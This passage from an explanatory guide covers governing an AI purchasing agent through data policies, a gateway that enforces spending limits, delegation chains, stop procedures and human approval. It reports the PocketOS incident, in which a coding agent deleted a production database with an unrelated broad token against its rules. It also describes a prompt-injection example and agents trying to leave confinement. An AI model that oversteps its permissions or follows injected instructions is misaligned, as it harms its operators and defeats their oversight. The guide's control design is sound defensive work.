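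The distributor could easily make a small version of the same mistake. It sells $18,000 of garden hoses a year, but suppose it sells them all between April and September. If "eight weeks' usual sales" is based on the yearly average, the agent could order about $2,800 of hoses in October, when nobody is buying any. The same limit would leave the shelves half empty in early summer, when eight weeks' sales are about $5,500. The finance chief should therefore define usual sales as the previous year's sales in the eight weeks after the same date. The data policy should record the period that each figure covers, and software should reject a figure whose period does not suit the decision.

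### What the law requires

Three of the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, which apply in both the EU and the UK, bear on automated decisions. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes. Accuracy requires the company to correct or erase wrong data promptly. Under the ICO's reading of minimisation, a company should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful one day.

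The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, on the same delayed timetable as its rules on human oversight. Article 10 requires providers to train, validate and test a system on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, to the extent that they control it. If the distributor bought a credit model for individual shopkeepers, the vendor would be responsible for the training data and the distributor for the applications it entered.

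These duties would probably not have covered Robodebt, even in Europe. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule. A company that limits its data policy to "AI systems" would leave the same gap, so the policy should cover every automated decision.

Regulators are still working out how the law applies to agents. The ICO's *Next steps* says the January report should not be treated as guidance. In May the ICO (2026) promised the government that it would publish guidance on agentic AI and a code of practice on AI. The October call for evidence closed on 20 November and the guidance is due in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), a blog post by an ICO executive director. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted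 a resolution on agentic AI in Brussels in November. LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* (2026) reports that the resolution centres on human oversight and existing data protection duties.

The distributor need not wait for the guidance. Legal 500 reports that the ICO already suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a defined purpose and permissions. Most of that information is in the distributor's schedule, so registering its agents now would waste only a few hours' work if the guidance turns out differently.

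### Whether narrow purposes waste a general agent

Many people who build or buy agents would say that these rules defeat the point of having one. The distributor could buy a reordering program for much less than an agent. It pays for the agent because the agent might find something that nobody thought to look for, perhaps a rise in complaints about a brand of paint a month before its sales fall. An agent that may read only stock counts and price lists will never find that. Some of the people the ICO consulted argued similarly that access to context helps a system learn and perform better, and that it could do much less without enough data and tools. The UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* accepts that agentic AI highlights tensions with existing data regulation, and invites evidence about them.

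The ICO replies that lawful agents will depend on tools for managing access to personal information, much as many organisations already give staff only the access they need. This states the law correctly but doesn't really answer the complaint that the law has drawbacks. A partial answer is to let the agent start with little access and request more during a task when it has a reason. Legal 500 notes that the ICO accepts the "friction" this adds. But if Marsh received 40 such requests a day, she would soon approve them without reading them.

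A better reply is that the objection treats reading data and acting on it as the same thing. Much of the distributor's data is about paint and compost, and the agent can read all of that without raising data protection issues. Even where it reads widely, it need not place an order directly on the basis of what it finds. The link between complaints and sales is an inference, so the agent may report it to Marsh, who can change the forecast. The company gets the discovery a day later than it otherwise would, after a person has looked at it.

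Sometimes the agent would do better with personal data that its purpose does not cover. Some of the people the ICO consulted suggested opening access gradually, as a system proves that it works. The distributor could also ask for evidence of the benefit. It could take a sample of last year's customer emails, remove the names, record the test as a separate purpose, and compare the agent's proposed orders with and without the emails. The head of sales could then weigh the estimated saving, say $12,000 a year, against reading every customer's correspondence. If the saving were only $300, keeping the narrow purpose would cost the distributor little.

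## Enforcing the limits before the action takes effect

The distributor now has a row of limits for its purchasing agent and a policy on the data the agent may act on, but both are still only documents. If the agent tried to order $40,000 of shelving, the purchasing system would accept the order from any login that can approve that amount, because nobody has set up the system to enforce the agent's $10,000 limit.

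### What the agent can do and what it may do

When people have access rights that exceed their authority, it seldom causes trouble. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, Bucci and Lu point out that norms and personal accountability keep people within their authority. Software has neither, so without explicit controls it acts to the limits of what it can do.

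The quickest way to set up the purchasing agent would be to give it Helen Marsh's login. The gap would then look like this:

| Resource | What the login can do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Approve up to $50,000 each | Place orders up to $10,000 each, within the totals |
| Supplier list | Read and edit | Read |
| Supplier bank details | Edit | Nothing |
| Email | Write to anyone | Ask approved suppliers questions |

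The company would be relying on the agent to behave well wherever the last two columns differ. An Australian regulator has found firms similarly relying on policy rather than technical restrictions.

The distributor can close some of the gaps at once by giving the agent its own login, with no access to bank details and no power to edit the supplier list. This control takes the least effort of any in the design, since it needs no further work when an order arrives. But most business systems grant access by type of action. They can let a login place orders, but few can enforce a limit such as "no more than $50,000 per supplier in any seven days".

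### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it in nine seconds with one request to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, at length. During a routine task, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete production data.

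The agent's written rules, as it later quoted them, prohibited destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asked for them. An employee would have understood that this prohibition applied even more strongly to a database.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system honoured it as it would a request from an ordinary script. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, down to a single project, but Abdelwahab accepts that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion requested by software took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now covers both kinds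 of deletion.

Crane and Railway each had a reason to blame the other, but they agree that the token allowed far more than Crane needed. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and the delay would have made it easy to reverse.

The distributor can copy the delay as well as the narrow credential. If the agent's orders waited in an outbox for 30 minutes before going to suppliers, anyone who noticed a mistake in that time could cancel them without asking a supplier's permission. The wait would rarely matter when restocking paint, and the company could exempt the few items whose prices change during the day.

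### Following one order through the checks

Limits on amounts and totals need software that checks each order just before it is sent. If the agent proposes to buy $6,200 of paint, for example, the software checks that amount and the resulting total against the limits.

The checking software first identifies which system made the request, so the agent needs its own login. It then looks up the agent's row in the current schedule. Bucci and Lu warn that a system that checks authority only at the start of a session may allow actions after someone has withdrawn the authority. For example, the agent might have logged in at eight o'clock and Marsh might have resigned at ten.

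Next come the tests:

| Test | Limit | With this order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in force | Until 31 March 2027, while Marsh is in post | In force | Pass |
| Hours | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Tuesday, 10.20 a.m. | Pass |
| Value | $10,000 | $6,200 | Pass |
| Rate | 25 orders an hour | 17 | Pass |
| Four-hour total | $100,000 | $77,200 | Pass |
| Seven-day total | $250,000 | $242,200 | Pass |
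| Supplier | Approved, with a record confirmed in the last 90 days | Confirmed 34 days ago | Pass |
| Supplier's seven-day total | $50,000 | $52,700 | **Fail** |
| Quantity | Eight weeks' usual sales | Five weeks | Pass |
| Free cancellation | Until noon the next working day | Yes | Pass |
| Splitting | $10,000 for similar goods within three days | $9,100, with Monday's order | Pass |

The software can allow an order, refer it to a person or refuse it. It should refer this one to Marsh, because she could buy the paint on her own authority. If she approves it, the record should show the order as hers. The software should refuse any order that the schedule never permits the agent to place, such as one from an unapproved supplier, whatever reason the agent gives.

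Sometimes the software will get no answer, perhaps because the supplier database is down. Bucci and Lu recommend that an action that would change something should then fail by default. Letting it proceed would remove the limits whenever a connection failed. Cases that need human judgement go to a queue for people to decide.

An agent that can place several orders at once may exceed a limit on their total even if the software checks each order. Suppose the agent has used $95,000 of its four-hour allowance and proposes two $4,000 orders at the same moment. If the software tests both before adding either to the total, both pass because each alone would bring the total to $99,000, but together they bring it to $103,000. The software should therefore test an order and reserve its value in a single step, so that the second order is tested against a total of $99,000 and fails.

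As the last step, Bucci and Lu would log the authority for each action, the version of the policy in force and the outcome. For the paint order, that means keeping Marsh's row as it stood on Tuesday, the totals at 10.20 and the name of the failed test. The system also needs to tell the agent why its order did not go through, or the agent may keep proposing it. "Supplier's weekly limit reached; referred to the owner" is enough. Bucci and Lu advise against revealing enough about the policy to help someone get around it.

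### Where the check has to sit

The check should run between the agent and the supplier, on a system the agent cannot alter. At the distributor, the agent would send proposed orders to a gateway, a separate program that tests each order and forwards those that pass. The gateway would hold the passwords for the purchasing system and the suppliers' websites. The agent would not have these passwords and could not edit the limits, the running totals or the records the tests use.

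A gateway is useful only if the agent has no other way to reach a supplier. Email is the easiest route to overlook. If a paint supplier treats an emailed request as an order, an agent that may send email can buy paint without using the purchasing system. The distributor should route the agent's outgoing email through the gateway too, and should tell suppliers that it orders only through the purchasing system.

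An IT administrator tired of complaints about blocked orders could raise a limit in a minute, so the gateway should accept a higher limit only after the finance chief has approved it from a separate login.

Many companies instead write the limit into the agent's instructions, such as "Never place an order above $10,000." An instruction isn't a check, because the model only tends to comply, and that tendency varies with whatever else it reads. The gateway compares two numbers and gives the same answer every time. If the agent followed its instructions 99.9% of the time, it would still break them about five times in the distributor's 5,000 orders a year, probably in unusual cases, where mistakes are more expensive.

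*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) similarly argues that prompts alone cannot reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. In its example, an agent with permission only to read documents opens a design document containing a malicious instruction to deploy the company's code. The instruction may affect the agent's reasoning, but the authorisation system denies the attempt because the agent has no permission to access the code. This protection works only if every attempt goes through the authorisation system.

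It is still worth telling the agent its limits, because it will then propose fewer orders that the gateway has to block.

The gateway cannot check whether its limits are correct, so if someone typed $100,000 instead of $10,000, it would enforce the $100,000 limit. Blycha and colleagues make the related legal point that a company's own enforcement software can determine which resources an agent reaches, but does not settle the authority under which the agent acts. Someone should therefore compare the gateway's settings with the signed schedule after every change.

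### The rule for stockbrokers

American stockbrokers have had to run checks of this kind for about fifteen years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against a firm that broke the rule, describes its main requirements, most of which have a counterpart in the purchasing agent's row:

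| Market Access Rule | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, in total, for each customer and for the broker | $100,000 in any four hours; $250,000 in any seven days |
| Prevent erroneous orders that exceed price or size limits, singly or over a short period | $10,000 per order; 25 orders an hour |
| Prevent orders that appear to be duplicates | Similar orders within three days count as one |
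| Keep a written description of the controls | The row itself and the gateway's settings |
| Review the controls at least yearly, with a certificate from the chief executive | Renewal by the finance chief before the row expires |

The rule requires the broker to "prevent" breaches of its capital limit, so even an accurate report at 9.45 of a breach at 9.31 does not satisfy it. The thresholds must also cover the whole firm, since twenty trading desks can each stay within a sensible limit while together risking more money than the firm has.

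### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, an error that lasted about 45 minutes cost it more than $460 million.

Knight used a program that divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, its staff installed new code for this program on seven of eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares bought so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting elsewhere and did not retest the function.

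The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. When trading opened, the eighth server therefore began sending small orders and could not detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

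From 8.01 a.m. until the market opened at 9.30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The distributor's order confirmations also failed as a control, because they went to a mailbox that nobody checked at weekends.

Knight had limits, but it had not connected the relevant ones to trading. The account where many of the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit. Across the firm, positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they had all gone into that account at a steady rate, an automatic link between the limit and the order program would have stopped trading within a second.

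Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account when the market opened, but the screen did not show the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also produced no automatic alerts and became inaccurate when trading was heavy. A separate control capped the price of many orders, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212.

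Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while it kept trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings and agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was a small fraction of the trading loss, which had already given Knight ample reason to want better controls.

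Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. Its staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, but it fixed only that particular problem.

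The distributor should therefore review its gateway by working backward from a possible loss. The finance chief can imagine $500,000 of unwanted stock bought by lunchtime and ask which piece of software would have blocked the order that took the total past $100,000. If the company was relying on somebody to notice, the gateway lacks a control to block that order.

### When one agent passes work to another

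The purchasing agent may create helpers, perhaps one to read quotations and another to compare delivery dates. Legally, they are all instruments through which Marsh acts, but the software still has to track which agents are acting for her and what each may do.

Bucci and Lu use the term attenuation for the principle that each agent passes on only part of its permissions. An agent that can read price lists and place orders might give a helper only the read access. The helper then cannot give anyone permission to place orders, because it has none. Some older systems can pass on only all of a user's access, so people tend to share passwords and nobody can tell afterwards who acted.

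Narrowing does not control totals, so the distributor's row requires every helper to share the agent's limits. The gateway adds each order to a single running total for the whole group.

Ibrahim and Li also propose limiting how many times agents can pass authority on. A bound of zero means an agent may not pass on any authority, and a bound of one allows a single step. A bound of one would suit the distributor, because its agent could create helpers but the helpers could not create their own. If every agent could create five more, three steps would produce 155 of them, and Marsh could not sensibly answer for agents she could not list.

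When an agent's authority is withdrawn, every agent working under it, directly or indirectly, must stop too. This is difficult if each agent carries a credential listing its permissions, because the credential normally stays the same until it expires. If credentials lasted an hour and Marsh withdrew the agent's authority at 9.05, a helper with a credential issued at 9.00 could continue until 10.00.

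Ibrahim and Li, researchers at Huawei, avoid this by storing the relationships centrally and checking them at each request. An agent may use a record only if

a person may use it herself + an unbroken chain of delegation leads from her to the agent + the agent's current session covers that record

All three conditions must hold at the time of the request. If Marsh removes her link to the purchasing agent, the chain to its helpers breaks immediately, so nobody has to find them one by one. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, no agent can gain access without such a chain.

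If the deputy purchasing manager had also delegated to the agent, perhaps while Marsh was on holiday, the agent would continue to act under that delegation after Marsh withdrew hers. The distributor should therefore allow only one delegation to each agent at a time. Even then, the agent may send an order at the same moment that Marsh withdraws its authority. Bucci and Lu regard this overlap as unavoidable and advise deciding beforehand whether such actions may finish.

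Ibrahim and Li also measured the delay from their checks. In simulated companies with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than seven milliseconds. Average times roughly doubled in the largest tests because a few checks were much slower. But the purchasing agent's limit allows one order every 144 seconds on average, so even a one-second check would make no practical difference. The tests did not measure how much harm the checks would prevent in a real company.

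### What the checks cost

The most visible cost is blocking good orders. If the gateway wrongly stopped 2% of the distributor's 5,000 orders a year, and each took $40 of staff time and delay to sort out, the cost would be $4,000 a year. Without the gateway, bad orders placed at full speed for four hours could commit the company to $2 million at the average order size, and it might lose a fifth of that, or $400,000. At those figures, the checks would cover their running cost if they prevented one such loss every 100 years, not counting the cost of building the gateway.

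A larger danger is that staff annoyed by blocked orders will find a way to avoid the gateway. The finance chief should look at each limit separately. If the supplier limit stops 30 orders in a month and Marsh approves 29 after examining them, the limit is probably too low. Bucci and Lu would treat any decision to relax enforcement as a risk decision that needs explicit authorisation, even when staff present it as a technical adjustment.

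Limits are harder to enforce in old systems. A purchasing system from 2009 may recognise only user accounts, each with one approval limit, and have no field for a seven-day total or for marking a user as software. Replacing it could take a year, but the gateway can stand in front of it. The old system then needs only one account with a $10,000 limit, and the gateway applies all the other rules. Ibrahim and Li's method similarly adds rules for agents on top of existing permissions and leaves people's access unchanged, though it only works if someone can express those permissions as relationships. However, a gateway holds passwords for many systems, so a thief who broke into it would gain more than from any single agent.

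The gateway cannot enforce some rules directly. The rule "The agent refers purchases based on a prediction of new demand" depends on the reason for buying, which the gateway cannot detect. The distributor could instead have the gateway check whether the item sold in the same weeks last year. This check would catch a new product but miss an order for too much of an existing one, which the quantity limit has to catch.

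The checks can also allow every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose the distributor lets the agent correct obvious errors in stock counts. The agent misreads a delivery note, reduces the count of compost from 400 bags to 40, and then orders 360 more. It is allowed both to correct a count and to reorder an item that has run low. Bucci and Lu observe that a series of components, each acting within its authority, can produce a result that nobody designed.

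Harmful sequences of actions, like harmful combinations of data, are too numerous to list. It is more practical to bar every system from changing any record on which its own limits or orders depend. An agent that suspected an error in a stock record would then have to report it, and someone in the warehouse would count the bags. Other harmful sequences will still get past the gateway, so the cumulative limits have to keep the loss affordable.

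### Stopping the agent

Somebody must be able to halt the agent when the limits are not enough. The stop should block every order from the agent and its helpers at the gateway, because a message asking the agent to stop would depend on the system that had just gone wrong. Blycha and colleagues mention a more forceful version. A platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026 can quarantine an agent from separate hardware if it tries to leave its confined environment.

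Stopping should be much easier than starting again:

| Who | May stop the agent | May restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Yes, without asking anyone | No |
| Helen Marsh | Yes | Yes, unless the cause was a suspected fault or a breached limit |
| Finance chief | Yes | Yes, after recording the cause |
| Gateway | Yes, automatically | No |
| Purchasing agent | Yes, it may pause itself | No |

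Any employee can be allowed to stop the agent, because a needless stop costs little. The agent places about 20 orders on an ordinary day, so if it were stopped for a morning, the buyers would place ten by hand, at a cost of perhaps $400. If the agent had gone wrong, it might commit $100,000 in that time, and the company might lose $20,000. Stopping it is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 2%. A warehouse worker who sees a third lorry of garden hoses arrive has more than enough reason to stop the agent.

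The gateway should also stop the agent automatically in certain conditions, such as when it blocks ten orders within an hour or when the orders it approved don't match those that suppliers received. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its program with those entering it. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, includes among its lessons controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the program that failed.

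Whoever stops the agent should not have to diagnose the fault first. The distributor's instructions could fit on a card by the purchasing desk:

1. Press stop. This blocks new orders and freezes the outbox.
2. Telephone Marsh or her deputy.
3. List the orders that have already gone to suppliers, and cancel the doubtful ones before noon the next working day.
4. Give the buyers the list of items running low.
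5. Look for the cause, and change nothing on the gateway until someone has found it.

The fourth step affects whether anyone will press the stop button. If the buyers have forgotten how to place orders by hand, or can't tell what is running low without the agent, stopping it in March will leave shelves empty, and staff will hesitate for longer than the four hours the limits depend on.

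## Choosing when a person must approve, and keeping the approval real

When the gateway refers an order to Helen Marsh, the company relies on her to judge it. The finance chief assumed in the calculation for doubtful orders that Marsh would catch every mistake. But people who receive many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to start approving them unread. The requests still interrupt their work but give the company little protection.

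### Four ways to involve a person

A person can approve each action before it takes effect, approve a class of similar actions in advance, object during a delay, or review an action afterwards. In practice, these options differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form | If nobody responds | Suits actions that are | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The order waits | Severe, hard to reverse and few | $7,000 of shelving made to order |
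| Approval of a class | Orders in the class go out until the approval expires | Moderate, much alike and numerous | Compost for the spring |
| Delay for objections | The order goes out | Moderate, reversible during the delay, and few enough to read | Regular stock between $5,000 and $10,000 |
| Review afterwards | The order stands | Minor, easy to reverse and numerous | Regular stock below $5,000 |

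When a company chooses which automated actions a person must approve, it should consider how severe and reversible they are before how many there are. If there are too many serious, irreversible actions for people to judge, the company has to reduce their number, because a lighter form of approval would leave most of them unchecked.

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, consulted on 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI (FSB, 2026). The FSB calls it "human-in-the-loop" when a person must approve every decision, and suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Under "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a person steps in periodically or only when necessary.

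Approving a class saves the most time. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* describes one of the FSB's case studies, in which an agent proposes fraud-detection rules and the bank's analysts approve every rule before the bank uses it. At the distributor, Marsh might approve "compost from the two contract suppliers, at no more than $5 a bag and 400 bags a week, until 31 March". If she spent half an hour on this approval and it covered 60 orders, that would be 30 seconds per order, and she would still have thought about the decision properly.

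People may define the class too broadly. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules approved anything written in a general programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost everything. A class called "garden goods" would also be too broad, and would have let the $9,400 of hoses through.

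A delay works only if someone checks the held orders before it ends. If Marsh opened the outbox every two hours, she would have a 25% chance of seeing an order that the gateway held for 30 minutes. The gateway should hold the larger orders until noon or four o'clock and release them just after she has checked them. When she is away, her deputy has to check them, or the orders should wait.

### How many orders one person can judge

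On an ordinary day the agent places about 20 orders. If judging one takes six minutes, reviewing them all would take Marsh two hours, a quarter of her working day, and almost all of the orders are fine. If the gateway referred only 5% to her, she would see about one a day.

The work becomes unmanageable if the company raises the agent's limits. Suppose that the distributor opens several branches and the finance chief considers letting the agent run at its full speed of 2,000 orders a day. Marsh still has two hours:

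| Orders a day | Orders referred at 5% | Time needed | Share of all orders she can judge in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6 minutes | 100% |
| 400 | 20 | 2 hours | 5% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 hours | 1% |

The general rule is

most orders a day = approver's minutes ÷ (share referred × minutes per order)

If one person has 120 minutes a day for reviews, each review takes six minutes and the agent refers 5% of orders, that person can review enough referrals for the agent to handle 400 orders a day. The finance chief can keep the agent to that limit, or raise it to 2,000 by finding five people with two hours each or by cutting the share of referrals to 1%.

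Cutting referrals, which looks like the cheapest option, gives the agent more authority because nobody has time to check its orders. Each day, 80 orders that the company had wanted a person to review would go out unreviewed, worth $480,000 at $6,000 each. If the finance chief isn't willing to lose a large part of that, the gateway should refuse the 80 orders.

When the approval queue is full, orders should wait, and none should go out merely because the time for a decision has passed. The gateway, rather than the agent, should put the orders with the largest possible loss first. If the agent chose which 20 of the 100 orders to show Marsh, it could leave out the ones she would have refused, even if nobody intended it.

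### How approval decays

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence of whether people read the requests. To test this, Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Approving the dangerous command had no effect.

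Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The results also suggest that a person would add little to the software. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of these. Together, the classifier and the testers would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They seem to have been worst at noticing the commands that the software missed, although six cases are too few to be sure.

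Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers had no stake in the code, so Marsh, who answers for the department's budget, would probably do better than 13.6%. The fall during a session is harder to dismiss, unless the testers who reached 50 requests were less careful to begin with.

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. This can work well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but the supplier may have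 already cut the steel by the time Marsh interrupts an order for custom shelving.

The best-known allegation of approval without real review concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a Cigna system that compares a patient's procedure with the diagnosis. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), Cigna used it to deny around 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, allegedly at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to 100 hours of review, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes a claim. One medical director allegedly denied 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

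Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Part of the dispute is whether a person must do the individual review that California's insurance law requires, or whether an algorithm can. On 31 March 2025 a federal court allowed a class action to proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, and Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial was set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

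No court has yet found the allegations true. But any company whose system records when a request was opened and when someone approved it has the same kind of evidence about itself, and should review those records before opposing lawyers do.

People also dismiss warnings about their own actions. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares, but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to notices published in 2024 by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override them all without reading them. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. The regulators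 fined the firm £61.6 million in total and criticised it for lacking a block that would have stopped the whole order.

Nobody at Citigroup could have had a good reason to sell $444 billion of shares that morning, so the trading system should have refused the order instead of asking the trader to confirm it. The distributor's gateway should likewise refuse an order for 40,000 bags of compost rather than refer it to Marsh.

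### What a weak check is worth

The share of mistakes that an approver catches changes which orders are worth referring. If Marsh catches only some of them, the earlier formula for doubtful orders becomes

threshold = 1 − cost of asking ÷ (loss if the order is wrong × share of mistakes caught)

For the $4,000 order, asking costs $40 and a mistake loses $800:

| Share of mistakes caught | Refer the order if the chance that it is right is below |
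|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 13.6% | 63% |

An approver as inattentive as the testers would be worth $40 only for orders with less than a 63% chance of being right, and the agent shouldn't propose orders that doubtful. The calculation is also a reason not to refer more orders as a precaution. If doubling the number of requests halved the share of mistakes that Marsh caught, the company would pay twice as much to catch roughly the same number of mistakes, or fewer if the extra orders were mostly sound.

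### Choosing from someone else's list

An attentive approver may still have little influence on a decision if the agent chooses which options she sees. Suppose the agent collects quotations for shelving from 12 approved suppliers and shows Marsh the three it ranks best. She reads them carefully for six minutes and picks the cheapest. She never learns about a fourth supplier she would have preferred, which charges 3% more but takes back unsold units.

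The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in 1997, distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative, so managers who sign whatever their well-informed staff propose have little of it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal power to sign. If the allegations about Cigna are right, its doctors were in this position, because PxDx had already picked out the claims to refuse.

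Part of that real authority may belong to the vendor. Park tested whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would change their recommendations when circumstances legitimately called for it, using 20 management decisions with two options each. He compared a Meta model before and after alignment, the training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty, and found that alignment made it substantially less able to change its recommendations. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In other tasks, alignment changed which stakeholders a model favoured.

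These scenarios were invented and involved difficult trade-offs, and restocking paint involves few of those. They still suggest that if Marsh asks the agent to think again and it recommends the same supplier, she should not treat that as confirmation. A better prompt may not help either, because the company cannot change the training the vendor has already done.

The distributor can return some of the real authority to her cheaply:

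- Each request states how many options the agent dropped and why.
- The gateway adds one of the dropped options, which it picks at random.
- Prices and stock figures come straight from the company's records, next to the agent's summary.
- Once a week Marsh chooses a supplier from the full set of quotations before she sees the agent's choice.

At half an hour each, the weekly comparisons would take about 25 hours a year. If she disagreed with the agent in 2 cases out of 50, its shortlists would be good enough for ordinary stock. If she disagreed in 15, somebody should find out what the agent was leaving out.

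### How many agents one person can oversee

The number of people a manager can supervise effectively, called the span of control, is limited. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that companies also need to know how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The paper gives no general number, but research on human managers suggests that it depends on the task and on how much the organisation will pay for reliability.

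For approvals, the distributor can work out an upper bound:

agents per approver = cases the approver can judge ÷ cases each agent refers

If Marsh can judge 20 cases a day and each agent refers five a day, she can oversee four agents. The number of agents alone is a poor guide to her workload, because one that negotiates with new suppliers may refer more cases than ten that reorder paint. Harder work also brings more questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

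Four would be too many in practice, because agents often have the same problem at the same time. If all four relied on the same supplier list and it went out of date, each might refer 20 orders that morning, and Marsh would have eight hours of work. Human buyers would notice the shared problem and send one person to ask her. The finance chief could plan for two agents, half the calculated number, and have the gateway group referrals with the same cause into one request. Marsh could then answer "use last month's list until noon" once instead of 80 times.

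The choice of approver matters as well as the number of cases they see. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in experience and authority can stop people from speaking up. They worry mainly about agents that are reluctant to challenge an instruction, but people may also be reluctant to challenge an agent. A deputy in her first month may hesitate to refuse an order that comes with a fluent page of reasons, particularly if an earlier refusal left a shelf empty. Marsh should tell her deputy that a mistaken refusal is a normal part of the job.

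### Keeping approvers attentive

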